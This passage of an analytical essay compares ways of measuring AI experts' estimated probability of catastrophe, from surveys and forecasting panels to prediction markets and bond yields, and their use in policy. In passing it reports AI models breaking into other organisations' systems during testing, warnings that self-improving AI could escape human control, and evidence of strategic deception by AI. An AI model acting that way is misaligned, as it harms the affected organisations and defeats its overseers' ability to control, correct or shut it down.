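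*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same reasoning in an appendix and extends it to other assets. If AGI were coming, shares in companies it could replace should be cheap, and shares in companies that supply it with chips or electricity should be expensive. If it were coming and dangerous, people might also bid up the prices of things they could enjoy in the time left. Share prices can help show which kind of future investors expect, whereas interest rates would rise whether or not AGI was dangerous.

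Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). On average, yields fell after a release, most clearly for long-term bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner. Under the formula, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or thought extreme outcomes less likely. It seems unlikely that GPT-4 reassured investors about extinction, but they may have expected a more dramatic model. The yields may also have moved for unrelated reasons, since there were few releases and bond markets react to many other things in the same weeks.

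### Why low rates prove less than they seem to

Bond investors may be wrong about AI. Most of them have no special knowledge of it, and pension funds and central banks have the most influence on prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish can reply to this objection that anyone who knows better has a chance to get rich. Even someone who expects extinction can sell long-term bonds short and collect their profit as soon as other investors become alarmed. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 2% to 5%, its price falls by 58%.

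That is an advantage over an extinction contract, but the trade pays off only if other investors become alarmed in time. If yields don't move until 2034, a short seller who is right about 2035 may run out of money before then. If nobody else becomes alarmed before the end, the short seller never profits. Low rates are therefore compatible with a minority of well-informed people who are very worried but can't afford to bet much on it.

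The formula also leaves out the fear of losing income. A worker who expects AI to take their job but doesn't expect to die has a reason to save more, and that saving pushes interest rates down. Economic growth might not help such workers if most of it goes to the owners of AI companies. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push rates up, even if nobody lending to them has thought about superintelligence. A one-point change in yields could come from any of these effects.

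The interest rate also depends heavily on *γ*. If *γ* is 2 instead of 1, ordinary growth of 2% adds four points to the rate rather than two. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how much existential risk would be acceptable in exchange for faster growth, found its results "extremely sensitive to humanity's level of risk aversion". It also notes a limitation that applies here: in the standard model, one parameter sets both people's attitude to risk and their willingness to shift consumption over time, although these could well differ.

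The biggest difficulty in using interest rates to track p(doom) is that small probabilities barely affect them. A 5% chance of extinction within 30 years adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the interest rate, and bond yields can move that much in a week. A small chance of extreme wealth also has little effect. If there is a 10% chance that AI makes everyone so rich within 30 years that an extra dollar is nearly worthless to them, investors will pay about 10% less for a 30-year bond, which raises its yield by only about 0.35 points a year. The 31% rate in the table appears only if people are almost sure of explosive growth.

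Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't regard extinction or explosive growth as likely in the next two or three decades. They are still consistent with the 2023 survey, in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%. If every bond investor raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within 30 years from 1% to 5%, the formula implies that yields would rise by about 0.14 percentage points, which is too little to reveal the change in their views.

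## Which methods detect a change of belief

Suppose that over six months nearly every AI researcher raises their p(doom) by five percentage points, and the true median rises from 5% to 10%, but they talk about it in public no more often than before. Most of the methods described so far would not detect this change for a long time.

A new round of the AI Impacts survey would show the change if enough people answered the question. With 1,321 answers in each round, the margin of error on a change in the mean is about 1.8 points. With 149, it is 5.2 points, so a five-point rise might be due to chance. A different mix of respondents could also produce the same rise. And someone has to run the survey and publish it, which could take years.

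LEAP would probably detect the change first. In its second wave, 120 computer scientists and industry staff responded. If they answered the same p(doom) question before and after the change, the margin of error would be 2.6 points if the correlation between their two answers was 0.8, or 3.7 points if it was 0.6. A five-point rise would exceed either margin. The delay depends on when the institute repeats the question, and its one repeat so far came after nine months. Taking part in the survey could also cause some of any rise.

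The Wikipedia table would hardly change. Only two of the 30 people who stayed on it gave a comparable new figure in 17 months, so we should expect fewer than one new figure over six months. If one person goes from 5% to 10%, the average of 39 entries rises by 0.13 percentage points. Correcting Bengio's entry changed the average six times as much. Signature counts would stay the same until someone circulated a new statement.

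The remaining methods don't survey AI researchers as a group. Metaculus users and traders would respond only if they learned of the researchers' reasons. Even then, the expected arrival date of general AI might not move, because people can think AI more dangerous without expecting it sooner. AIRO's models would detect the change only if they found evidence of it on the web. Bond yields would barely move, even if every investor came to share the researchers' new view.

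### When only willingness to speak changes

If worried researchers become twice as willing to speak in public, the number of warnings doubles within days, even if nobody's beliefs change. In the earlier example, where a tenth of experts held a high figure and those figures were ten times as likely to get into print, the share of high figures on a list would rise from 53% to 69%. If unworried researchers also became twice as willing to speak, the list would double in length and the share would stay at 53%. Counting reassuring remarks as well as warnings is therefore useful, because if both rise together, people are probably just talking more.

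Anonymous surveys are safer because people can answer without taking a public position. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a gap between private and public views among American national security professionals. Survey respondents largely agreed that mandatory regulation was necessary, but this had not led to "broad public calls for the same".

However, people who are more willing to speak may also be more willing to answer surveys. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If those people became twice as likely to reply, they would make up 55% of respondents, and the median would rise from 5% to at least 10%. The result would match the one in the first thought experiment, even though nobody had changed their mind.

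LEAP's matched comparison would be unaffected at first, but panelists might then read the warnings and revise their estimates. That would be a real change of belief, even though the warnings contained no new evidence about AI. Metaculus users, traders and AIRO's models might react to the same headlines. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) says that opinions about AI behaviour, like the behaviour itself, can "move markets and reshape conversations overnight". A change in experts' willingness to speak could therefore shift the results of nearly all the fast methods at once, although almost none of them would detect a doubling of p(doom) that experts kept to themselves.

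### The methods compared

| Method | Defined population | Same people | Same wording | Frequency | Incentive for accuracy | Reasons recorded | Main false alarm | Main miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote lists | No | Some | No | Continuous | None | Often | More people speak out | Silent changes of mind |
| Signed statements | Partly | No | Within one statement | Irregular | None | By a few signatories | Wider circulation | Loss of support |
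| AI Impacts surveys | Yes | No | Almost | Four rounds since 2016 | None | Rarely | Worried people reply more | Changes between rounds |
| Delphi study | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Three rounds in late 2025 | None | Yes | Influence of other experts | Everything since November 2025 |
| 2022 tournament | Partly | Mostly | Yes | June to October 2022 | Prizes, but not for accurate p(doom) | Yes | Influence of teammates | Everything since October 2022 |
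| LEAP | Yes | Mostly | When a question is repeated | Monthly, with few repeats | Prizes on near-term questions | Yes | Effect of taking part | Views of newcomers to the field |
| Metaculus | No | Unknown mix | Yes | Continuous | Points | Sometimes | New forecasters | What experts think |
| AIRO | Four AI models | Until better models appear | Yes | Weekly | None | Yes | New models or repeated news | Unpublished views |
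| Prediction markets | No | No | Within one contract | Continuous | Money | No | A few rich traders | Beliefs about extinction |
| Government bonds | No | No | No question asked | Continuous | Money | No | Other economic news | Small probabilities |

Only LEAP has a defined population, mostly the same respondents over time and a plan to continue for years. Its weakness is that it seldom repeats a question.

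### Summer 2025 to late 2026

The methods give these readings for the period:

- Quote lists and news reports contain many more warnings, including those that followed Coxon's resignation in early September 2026. Later that month, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more.
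- *Pacing the Frontier* gained 1,171 signatures, but Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague", and no earlier statement with the same text exists for comparison.
- AI Impacts has published no round from these months.
- The Delphi study and the survey that Sandle reported each give a single reading. The answers that O’Donovan and colleagues collected date from before the period.
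- The 2022 tournament had ended long before.
- LEAP's matched answers on AI's impact rose modestly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The institute asked about catastrophe once, in a wave that closed on 10 June 2026.
- Metaculus's median date for general AI moved about three years earlier between October 2025 and late 2026.
- AIRO's first published forecasts date from 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, so they offer no earlier figure to compare.
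- Prediction markets priced Anthropic's valuation and the chance of a burst bubble, neither of which measures p(doom).
- Bond yields can't reveal a change of a few percentage points in anyone's estimate of extinction.

So LEAP's experts came to expect somewhat more of AI, and many more insiders were warning about it in public. A few named people also described changing their minds. Christiano said he "now" saw a meaningful near-term risk. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock", even after three years of evaluating AI. His colleague Stephanie Chan reported being surprised every few months despite repeatedly updating predictions. Rahtz and Chan were commenting on the speed of progress, and neither gave a probability of catastrophe.

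We can't conclude that the typical AI researcher's p(doom) rose, let alone by how much, because no one has yet surveyed the same people about catastrophe before and after September 2026. The timing of the warnings doesn't show whether researchers became more worried or more willing to speak, because reasons for both arrived together. Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, and that Meta reported a similar case in August. More than a thousand AI company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of July, which probably made it easier for others to speak.

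LEAP's figures suggest looking for a change in short-term estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the experts' overall probability of an AI catastrophe (10% threshold) as 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, compared with 1% and 10% if progress is rapid. So if the experts became certain of rapid progress but kept their views of its dangers, their estimate would more than triple for 2030 and double for 2100. This is rough, because medians don't combine exactly. Still, people who came to expect faster progress during 2026 probably raised their estimates for the next few years proportionally more than their estimates for the century.

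### Do insiders lead the surveys?

People inside AI companies see some of the evidence first. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that AI wrote less than 10% of the code that Anthropic's developers approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's staff could watch this second change as it happened, but most LEAP panelists had submitted their latest risk forecasts by 10 June. Veiga notes that one of the models behind OpenAI's July incident was still in internal testing.

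Insiders' public predictions have a mixed record. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by a date that proved too early, but he was right that its share would grow, at least at Anthropic. Early access to a model also reveals more about what it can do than about how governments will respond or whether humanity would survive a loss of control.

LEAP could test whether insiders change their views before other experts do. If they do, its industry experts should raise their risk estimates first, and its economists and policy staff should follow once the new systems become public. With 57 industry respondents, the margin of error on a matched change in the mean would be about 3.8 points, so LEAP could detect only a large lead. Until someone runs such a test, an insider's warning is a good reason to repeat a survey early, but we can't use it to predict the results.

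### Are panels too slow?

Surveys of all kinds lag behind events. The Institute for Security and Technology released its survey results on 2 September 2026, but the survey had closed before the summer's security incidents. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure the incidents would have influenced the answers, and said many respondents had needed to update their predictions in recent months. The published figures are therefore a baseline. Before the incidents, 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050, so the median estimate was below 5%.

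Panels may have an additional delay if people stay close to their earlier answers. Suppose each new answer is a mixture:

*new answer = a × previous answer + (1 − a) × current belief*

If *a* is one half and someone's belief has risen from 5% to 10%, they answer 7.5% the next time and 8.75% the time after that. The first rise, of 2.5 points, is just within the 2.6-point margin of error, so the institute might not detect the change until it asked a third time.

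LEAP's panelists show little sign of being this anchored. About a quarter of the matched experts and superforecasters moved by more than a full level on the impact scale in nine months, which is hard to reconcile with people copying their old answers. LEAP's organisers could measure anchoring by showing a random half of the panel their earlier forecasts and hiding them from the rest.

### Do markets react first?

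Traders can respond to news in minutes, but they respond to anything that affects the payout, including government restrictions such as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Fortune reports that officials' concerns also delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If regulators become more worried, an AI company's share price may fall even though researchers and traders think the technology is as safe as before. Researchers' p(doom) could also double without changing next year's sales.

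A sudden price change is therefore most useful as a reason to ask experts what they think. Treating it as an early measure of p(doom) assumes that traders, many of whom may have no view on extinction, were reacting to the same thing as the experts.

### When agreement is not independent evidence

If five methods all show rising concern, they seem to confirm one another. How much they do depends on whether their errors are independent. If *m* readings are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth as much as this number of independent readings:

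*m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

With five readings and a correlation of 0.8, that is only 1.2.

Some of the overlap comes from counting the same people more than once. On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers warned in a paper that AI systems which improve themselves could escape human control. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) describes the researchers as some of AI's top minds. They included Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement and appear in the Wikipedia table. 정 reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Dawn Song of Meta also took part. All three had signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months earlier. Counting the 22 researchers as a new group would count these five people again.

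The forecasting methods also draw on related AI models. Alexander explains that the specialised AI forecasters are usually adapted from frontier models such as ChatGPT and Claude. AIRO uses models from the same companies, and other AI systems compete on Metaculus and trade on Kalshi. If these models all overreact to alarming headlines, the estimates from AIRO, Metaculus and prediction markets could rise together.

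The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP and AIRO, ran the 2022 tournament and was a partner in the national security survey. Similar definitions make the results easier to compare, but a mistake in one can affect several studies. The Delphi experts influenced one another more directly. Anonymity limits the pressure to conform, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* points out, but it doesn't make the later answers independent.

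Respondents' reliance on the same sources is less of a problem for measuring their beliefs than for estimating the risk. If LEAP and an AI Impacts survey both recorded higher estimates, that would be useful evidence that beliefs had changed, because the two have different weaknesses. But if both groups of respondents had read the same list of p(doom) figures, it would be poor evidence that the risk itself had risen. If AIRO's models were then given the two surveys and raised their forecasts too, that would add almost no evidence for either conclusion.

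AIRO's forecast for 2050 was three times that of LEAP's experts, so its models were not simply copying the panel, though they may have relied on other published estimates.

A better comparison would put the same dated questions to each group. Bright Line Watch, a project in which political scientists monitor American democracy, has done this for other subjects. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from experts, Metaculus and three AI forecasting systems, with expert answers for six of the events. It also gives the forecast dates. One system made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts had until 27 July, so news alone could have created a gap between forecasters who would have agreed on the same day.

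Organisers of AI risk surveys could also measure how much published figures influence respondents by showing a random half of them the latest median p(doom) before asking for their own. If that half's answers were much closer to the published median than the other half's, agreement between successive surveys would be weaker evidence about the risk.

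## What each method can do for governance

Expert views on AI risk already reach lawmakers and officials, though usually as quotations and seldom as measurements.

### How these views enter official work

At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read Sam Altman a sentence from 2015 in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. The quote raised the subject of extinction at the hearing but did not lead to a discussion of it.

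The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, cites the signed one-sentence statement on extinction as a sign that some leading researchers take the danger seriously. It notes that the statement doesn't mention loss of control. It also says that expert opinion can offer guidance where research is scarce but "cannot replace research".

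The later editions describe disagreement among experts without measuring it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides experts into those who find loss of control implausible, those who find it likely, and those who see a modest risk that deserves attention because the stakes are high. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions only two groups, those who find it implausible and those who find it likely enough to merit attention. Neither edition counts the experts in each group, so the change in wording is not evidence that opinion changed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the three-group description, and someone who reads it in both documents might mistake it for two separate judgements.

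Bengio, who chairs the report, and Hinton, a senior adviser, have both given probabilities in public, but the report doesn't include them. Another senior adviser, Thomas Dietterich, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey, so agreement on a single figure was always unlikely. Bengio and colleagues instead trace the disagreement to differing views on what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to undermine control, and where people will deploy them. This is more useful to an official than a median would be, because capability tests can provide evidence on the first question and a government can restrict deployment directly.

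The report does use probabilities for narrower questions. In a pilot study it cites, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. Superforecasters gave 8%, and forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The report also presents four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches people at most cognitive work. It calls all four plausible and recommends planning for several of them.

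Forecasts have reached economic officials too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares what economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public expect. The team had discussed the project at a seminar of the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the economy and the cost of bills. The seminar does not show whether officials acted on the forecasts.

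### The survey of national security officials

The Institute for Security and Technology's survey, released in September 2026, is the most direct attempt to learn what American officials think. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. The organisers sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked respondents to suggest other participants and offered each respondent $150.

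The main results on catastrophic risk were:

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Probability that AI causes extinction within 50 years | More than half of respondents gave less than 1% |
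| Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% chose less than 1%; 26% chose 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The 33% is hard to interpret because "outside human control" can mean many things. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires "no clear path to regaining control". A model that escaped from a test for a weekend might meet the first definition but clearly not the second. Most respondents probably had something milder than a lasting takeover in mind, since they gave much lower figures for a catastrophe.

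The press release led with another result, that a "majority" put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The majority is therefore 34 of the 56, and those 34 are 31% of everyone who took the survey. According to a heading in the appendix, "most experts" place the risk above their threshold, but only 25 of the 56 clearly did. The nine could be on either side of their limit, because someone who expects a 1.5% risk and would accept 4% would choose the same range for both.

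Sample size can't correct for who gets invited, although the foreword describes it as a safeguard against a group "overly biased in either direction". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may overrepresent people who already consider AI an important policy issue.

News outlets led with different results. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) put loss of control in the headline. The word "dozens" is well supported. If all 111 respondents answered the question, about 97 gave at least 10%, and at least 83 of those must have had government experience. Cybersecurity Dive led with slow responses to AI threats and weak legal frameworks. Officials who read only one of these articles would have formed different ideas of what worries the profession, depending on which one they read.

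### Which method suits which decision

Named quotes and signatures work well for **putting an issue on the agenda**. Lawmakers can call the speaker to testify, and one credible insider is reason enough to hold a hearing. Broad surveys can also help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) reported that almost all the foreign policy experts surveyed agreed that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. Prediction markets would mislead here, because a risk that nobody trades has no price, and officials could take the lack of a price as a sign of safety.

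Events can do the same thing faster. By early August 2026, after the security incidents in July, a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. The officials' survey, which had closed in mid-July, was still unpublished.

To **rank risks**, a government needs the same experts to judge many risks on the same scale, as in the MIT Delphi study. The order is more reliable than the percentages if the categories are sensible. A list of quotes can't provide a ranking because most speakers discuss the one risk that worries them. Readers also tend to treat rankings as forecasts. Axios, for example, opened its article on the Delphi study with a "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions, although a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to meet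 the study's definition.

Even a ranking depends on how the organisers present the options. In the officials' survey, 72% of respondents put adversarial misuse among the top three threats, compared with 39% for humans gradually ceding agency to AI. Everyone saw the options in the same order, and people may favour the ones they read first.

Events that outsiders can verify make better **triggers for action** than opinions do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes California's Senate Bill 53, which includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier AI should identify, respond to and report. Suppose a law instead imposed restrictions whenever experts' average p(doom) passed 10%. If the true average stayed at 8% and each survey had a margin of error of three points, about one survey in ten would exceed 10% by chance. With a new sample every quarter,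 a false alarm within two years would be more likely than not.

Event triggers also have weaknesses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds no common, clear definition of "loss of control", so a company could argue that its incident doesn't count. A trigger is also useless if nothing happens before the disaster, and while 39% of the officials were confident that reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, another 39% were sceptical. An expert panel could help by forecasting which events are likely to come early enough.

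To **choose between policies**, officials need estimates of what each policy would change. Karger and colleagues asked respondents how six proposals would affect economic growth and labour force participation, and separately whether they supported them. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI and 37.4% supported a universal basic income. These figures are worth keeping separate from the estimates of effects, because support also depends on values, on which economists have no special authority. A p(doom) is of little help with this choice, since two people who both say 10% may disagree about which law would lower it.

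To **check whether a policy worked**, a government should record forecasts of observable outcomes before it acts, then compare them with what happens. Asking experts for a new p(doom) would partly measure their hopes for the policy. During the 2023 adversarial collaboration, for example, estimates fell before anyone could know whether the political response would work.

Incident counts can also mislead if the policy changes the share of incidents that companies report. Suppose companies have 100 serious incidents a year and report 20. A new law halves the incidents to 50 and raises the reporting rate to 80%. Reports double to 40, and the law appears to have failed. Regular inspections of a random sample of companies, before and after the law, would avoid this problem.

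### Why "risk if the law passes" is not the law's effect

Conditional forecasts, like LEAP's for slow and rapid AI progress, seem ideal for policy. Forecasters can estimate the risk if a law passes and the risk if it doesn't, and the difference should be the law's effect.

But laws pass for reasons. Suppose the next few years turn out either calm or alarming, and the law cuts the risk of a serious AI disaster by a quarter in both cases:

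| | Calm years | Alarming years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of such years | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that the law passes | 10% | 80% |
| Risk of disaster without the law | 2% | 20% |
| Risk of disaster with the law | 1.5% | 15% |

The law has a 31% chance of passing overall, and most of that chance comes from the alarming years. A forecaster who reasons perfectly should therefore put the risk at 12.0% if it passes and 3.6% if it doesn't. The law seems to more than triple the risk, even though it makes everyone safer. Passing it regardless of circumstances would lower the overall risk from 7.4% to about 5.6%.

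A conditional market has the same problem. One version uses two contracts. The first pays $1 if the law passes, and the second pays $1 if the law passes and a disaster follows. In the example they should cost 31 cents and 3.7 cents, and dividing the second price by the first gives the 12%. Another version cancels all trades and returns the money if the law fails. In both versions, traders have to consider what kind of world passes such a law to make money, so better forecasters will reproduce the misleading comparison more accurately. Small pricing errors also matter more than usual. If the second contract costs one cent too much, the implied conditional risk rises by 3.2 percentage points, which is more than the law's true effect.

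There are several imperfect ways around this problem. Forecasters can estimate the risk with and without the law in alarming years only (15% and 20%), but they have to think of every circumstance that matters. They can also estimate the law's effect directly, as Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but nobody can score those answers because we can only observe what happens with the law or without it, not both. A government could also choose at random which regions get a pilot scheme first, so that the choice doesn't depend on how alarming the times are. This is practical for retraining but almost inconceivable for a ban on superintelligence.

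The same caution applies to conditional forecasts about technology. Experts in the Chicago paper expect American labour-force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, but they attribute only about half of that fall to AI. Treating all seven points as AI's effect would roughly double their estimate of it.

### When people have a reason to move the number

Most respondents to today's surveys have little to gain by misstating their views. They would have more to gain if Congress's decision to act depended on a survey result. In the officials' survey, the press release led with a majority that would have disappeared if six of the 56 answers had been different. A respondent who favours regulation could overstate their estimate of the risk or understate how much risk they would accept, and nobody could prove that either answer was insincere.

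Organisers can reduce the temptation by reporting the whole distribution and by never tying an automatic consequence to one figure.

Talk of catastrophe may bring companies publicity or favourable rules, as critics of the 2023 statement suspected, but it can also bring restrictions and frighten customers. Because these incentives conflict, readers can't correct for them by simply raising or lowering every executive's p(doom). Some of the officials were suspicious of the industry in general. One complained that companies "manipulate the definitions of AGI and ASI [artificial superintelligence] to create hype for investment", and others worried that a government without its own experts has to take vendors' claims on trust.

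Traders can manipulate prices, and experiments have given different results on how long the effect lasts. In a laboratory market that Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter described in 2006, some participants had an extra incentive to push the price up. The others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices stayed as accurate as before. But these participants knew manipulators were present, and traders in real markets may not. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied large uninformative trades in real election markets, including some they made themselves in 2000, and found that the trades had little effect on prices beyond short periods.

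In a more recent and less reassuring experiment, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi moved the prices of 817 Manifold markets at random and could still detect the effect 60 days later, though it had faded somewhat. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. So even if an election market with millions of dollars in it resists manipulation, a lobbyist could still afford to move the price of an AI disaster contract that only a few dozen people trade.

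Public hostility can also end a government market before it starts. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would have bet on political and military developments in the Middle East, including combinations of events such as how American policy might affect the region. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as betting on terrorism, pointing to examples on the project's website such as an assassination. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, so nobody learned whether its prices would have been accurate. An official market on deaths caused by AI would probably meet the same objection.

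### Should expert probabilities guide policy at all?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against using estimates of existential risk from AI in policy in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that without past cases or an established theory, the estimates amount to guesses, and that expressing them as numbers makes them seem more reliable than they are. They also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that another person's intuition is not such a reason. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Kapoor was one of its writers.

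Defenders of numerical estimates reply that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the same wording. If they had used numbers, they would have discovered the disagreement before the report went out.

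Decisions also imply probabilities, whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. It pays for itself if the risk is above

*$10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%*

A minister who rejects the measure because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Critics can answer that the "tenth" is as much a guess as the p(doom), and that this formula can justify any measure if the imagined loss is large enough.

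In this example, whether the dispute matters depends on how much the measure costs. Most estimates by experts and forecasters for this century are above 0.1%, the break-even risk for the $10 billion measure, so a government could adopt it without deciding who is right. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the break-even risk would be 10%. Serious estimates fall on both sides of that, and there is no good way to tell which are better. The critics' case is strongest for expensive measures like this, because the decision depends on which estimates are right.

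A hurried reader could misunderstand a graded description of risk as easily as a percentage. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scores experiments by how well they measure what they are supposed to measure and how far the results apply outside the laboratory, then converts the scores into verbal judgements of plausibility. It finds emerging support for strategic deception by AI systems, while the evidence that they recognise their own situation remains "highly contested". These judgements show a policymaker where the evidence is thin, which a p(doom) doesn't. But the paper also warns that its finding of "weak plausibility" reflects immature testing methods and doesn't mean the risk is low.

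Expertise in AI doesn't settle how much risk to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that governments haven't agreed on a risk tolerance for AI and argues that setting one requires democratic deliberation. The officials' own limits on acceptable risk ranged from below 1% to above 20%. They agreed far more about particular uses of AI. For example, 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which shows that officials with very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe can support the same rule. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions should be off limits "regardless of the odds". In July 2026, before the survey's results came out, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved similar language on nuclear launches.

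### How economists read panels and prices together

Central banks have long worked with two imperfect measures of what people expect. In the United States, a panel of professional forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has predicted the economy every quarter since 1968. Bond prices provide a second forecast of inflation. If an ordinary ten-year government bond yields 4.2% and an inflation-protected one yields 1.9%, investors do equally well from both when inflation averages about 2.3%.

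The panel and the bond market sometimes disagree sharply. During the financial crisis in late 2008, the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-protected ten-year bonds fell close to zero. Taken literally, this meant investors expected almost no inflation for a decade, while the panel still expected about 2.5% a year. Inflation-protected bonds are harder to sell than ordinary ones, and investors desperate for cash were selling them, which raised their yields and narrowed the gap. An economist who had only the bond prices could have mistaken a shortage of buyers for a collapse in expected inflation. In calmer times, bond prices are valuable because they react within minutes, while the panel reports once a quarter.

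Economists can weigh the two measures because they see the actual inflation rate every month and have learned over decades how each measure goes wrong. p(doom) will never have such a record, but some nearer-term questions about AI could. Karger and colleagues' respondents have already forecast labour-force participation for 2030. If an exchange offered a well-funded contract on the same official statistic, officials could follow both the panel's forecast and the market price, and learn in 2030 which had been closer.
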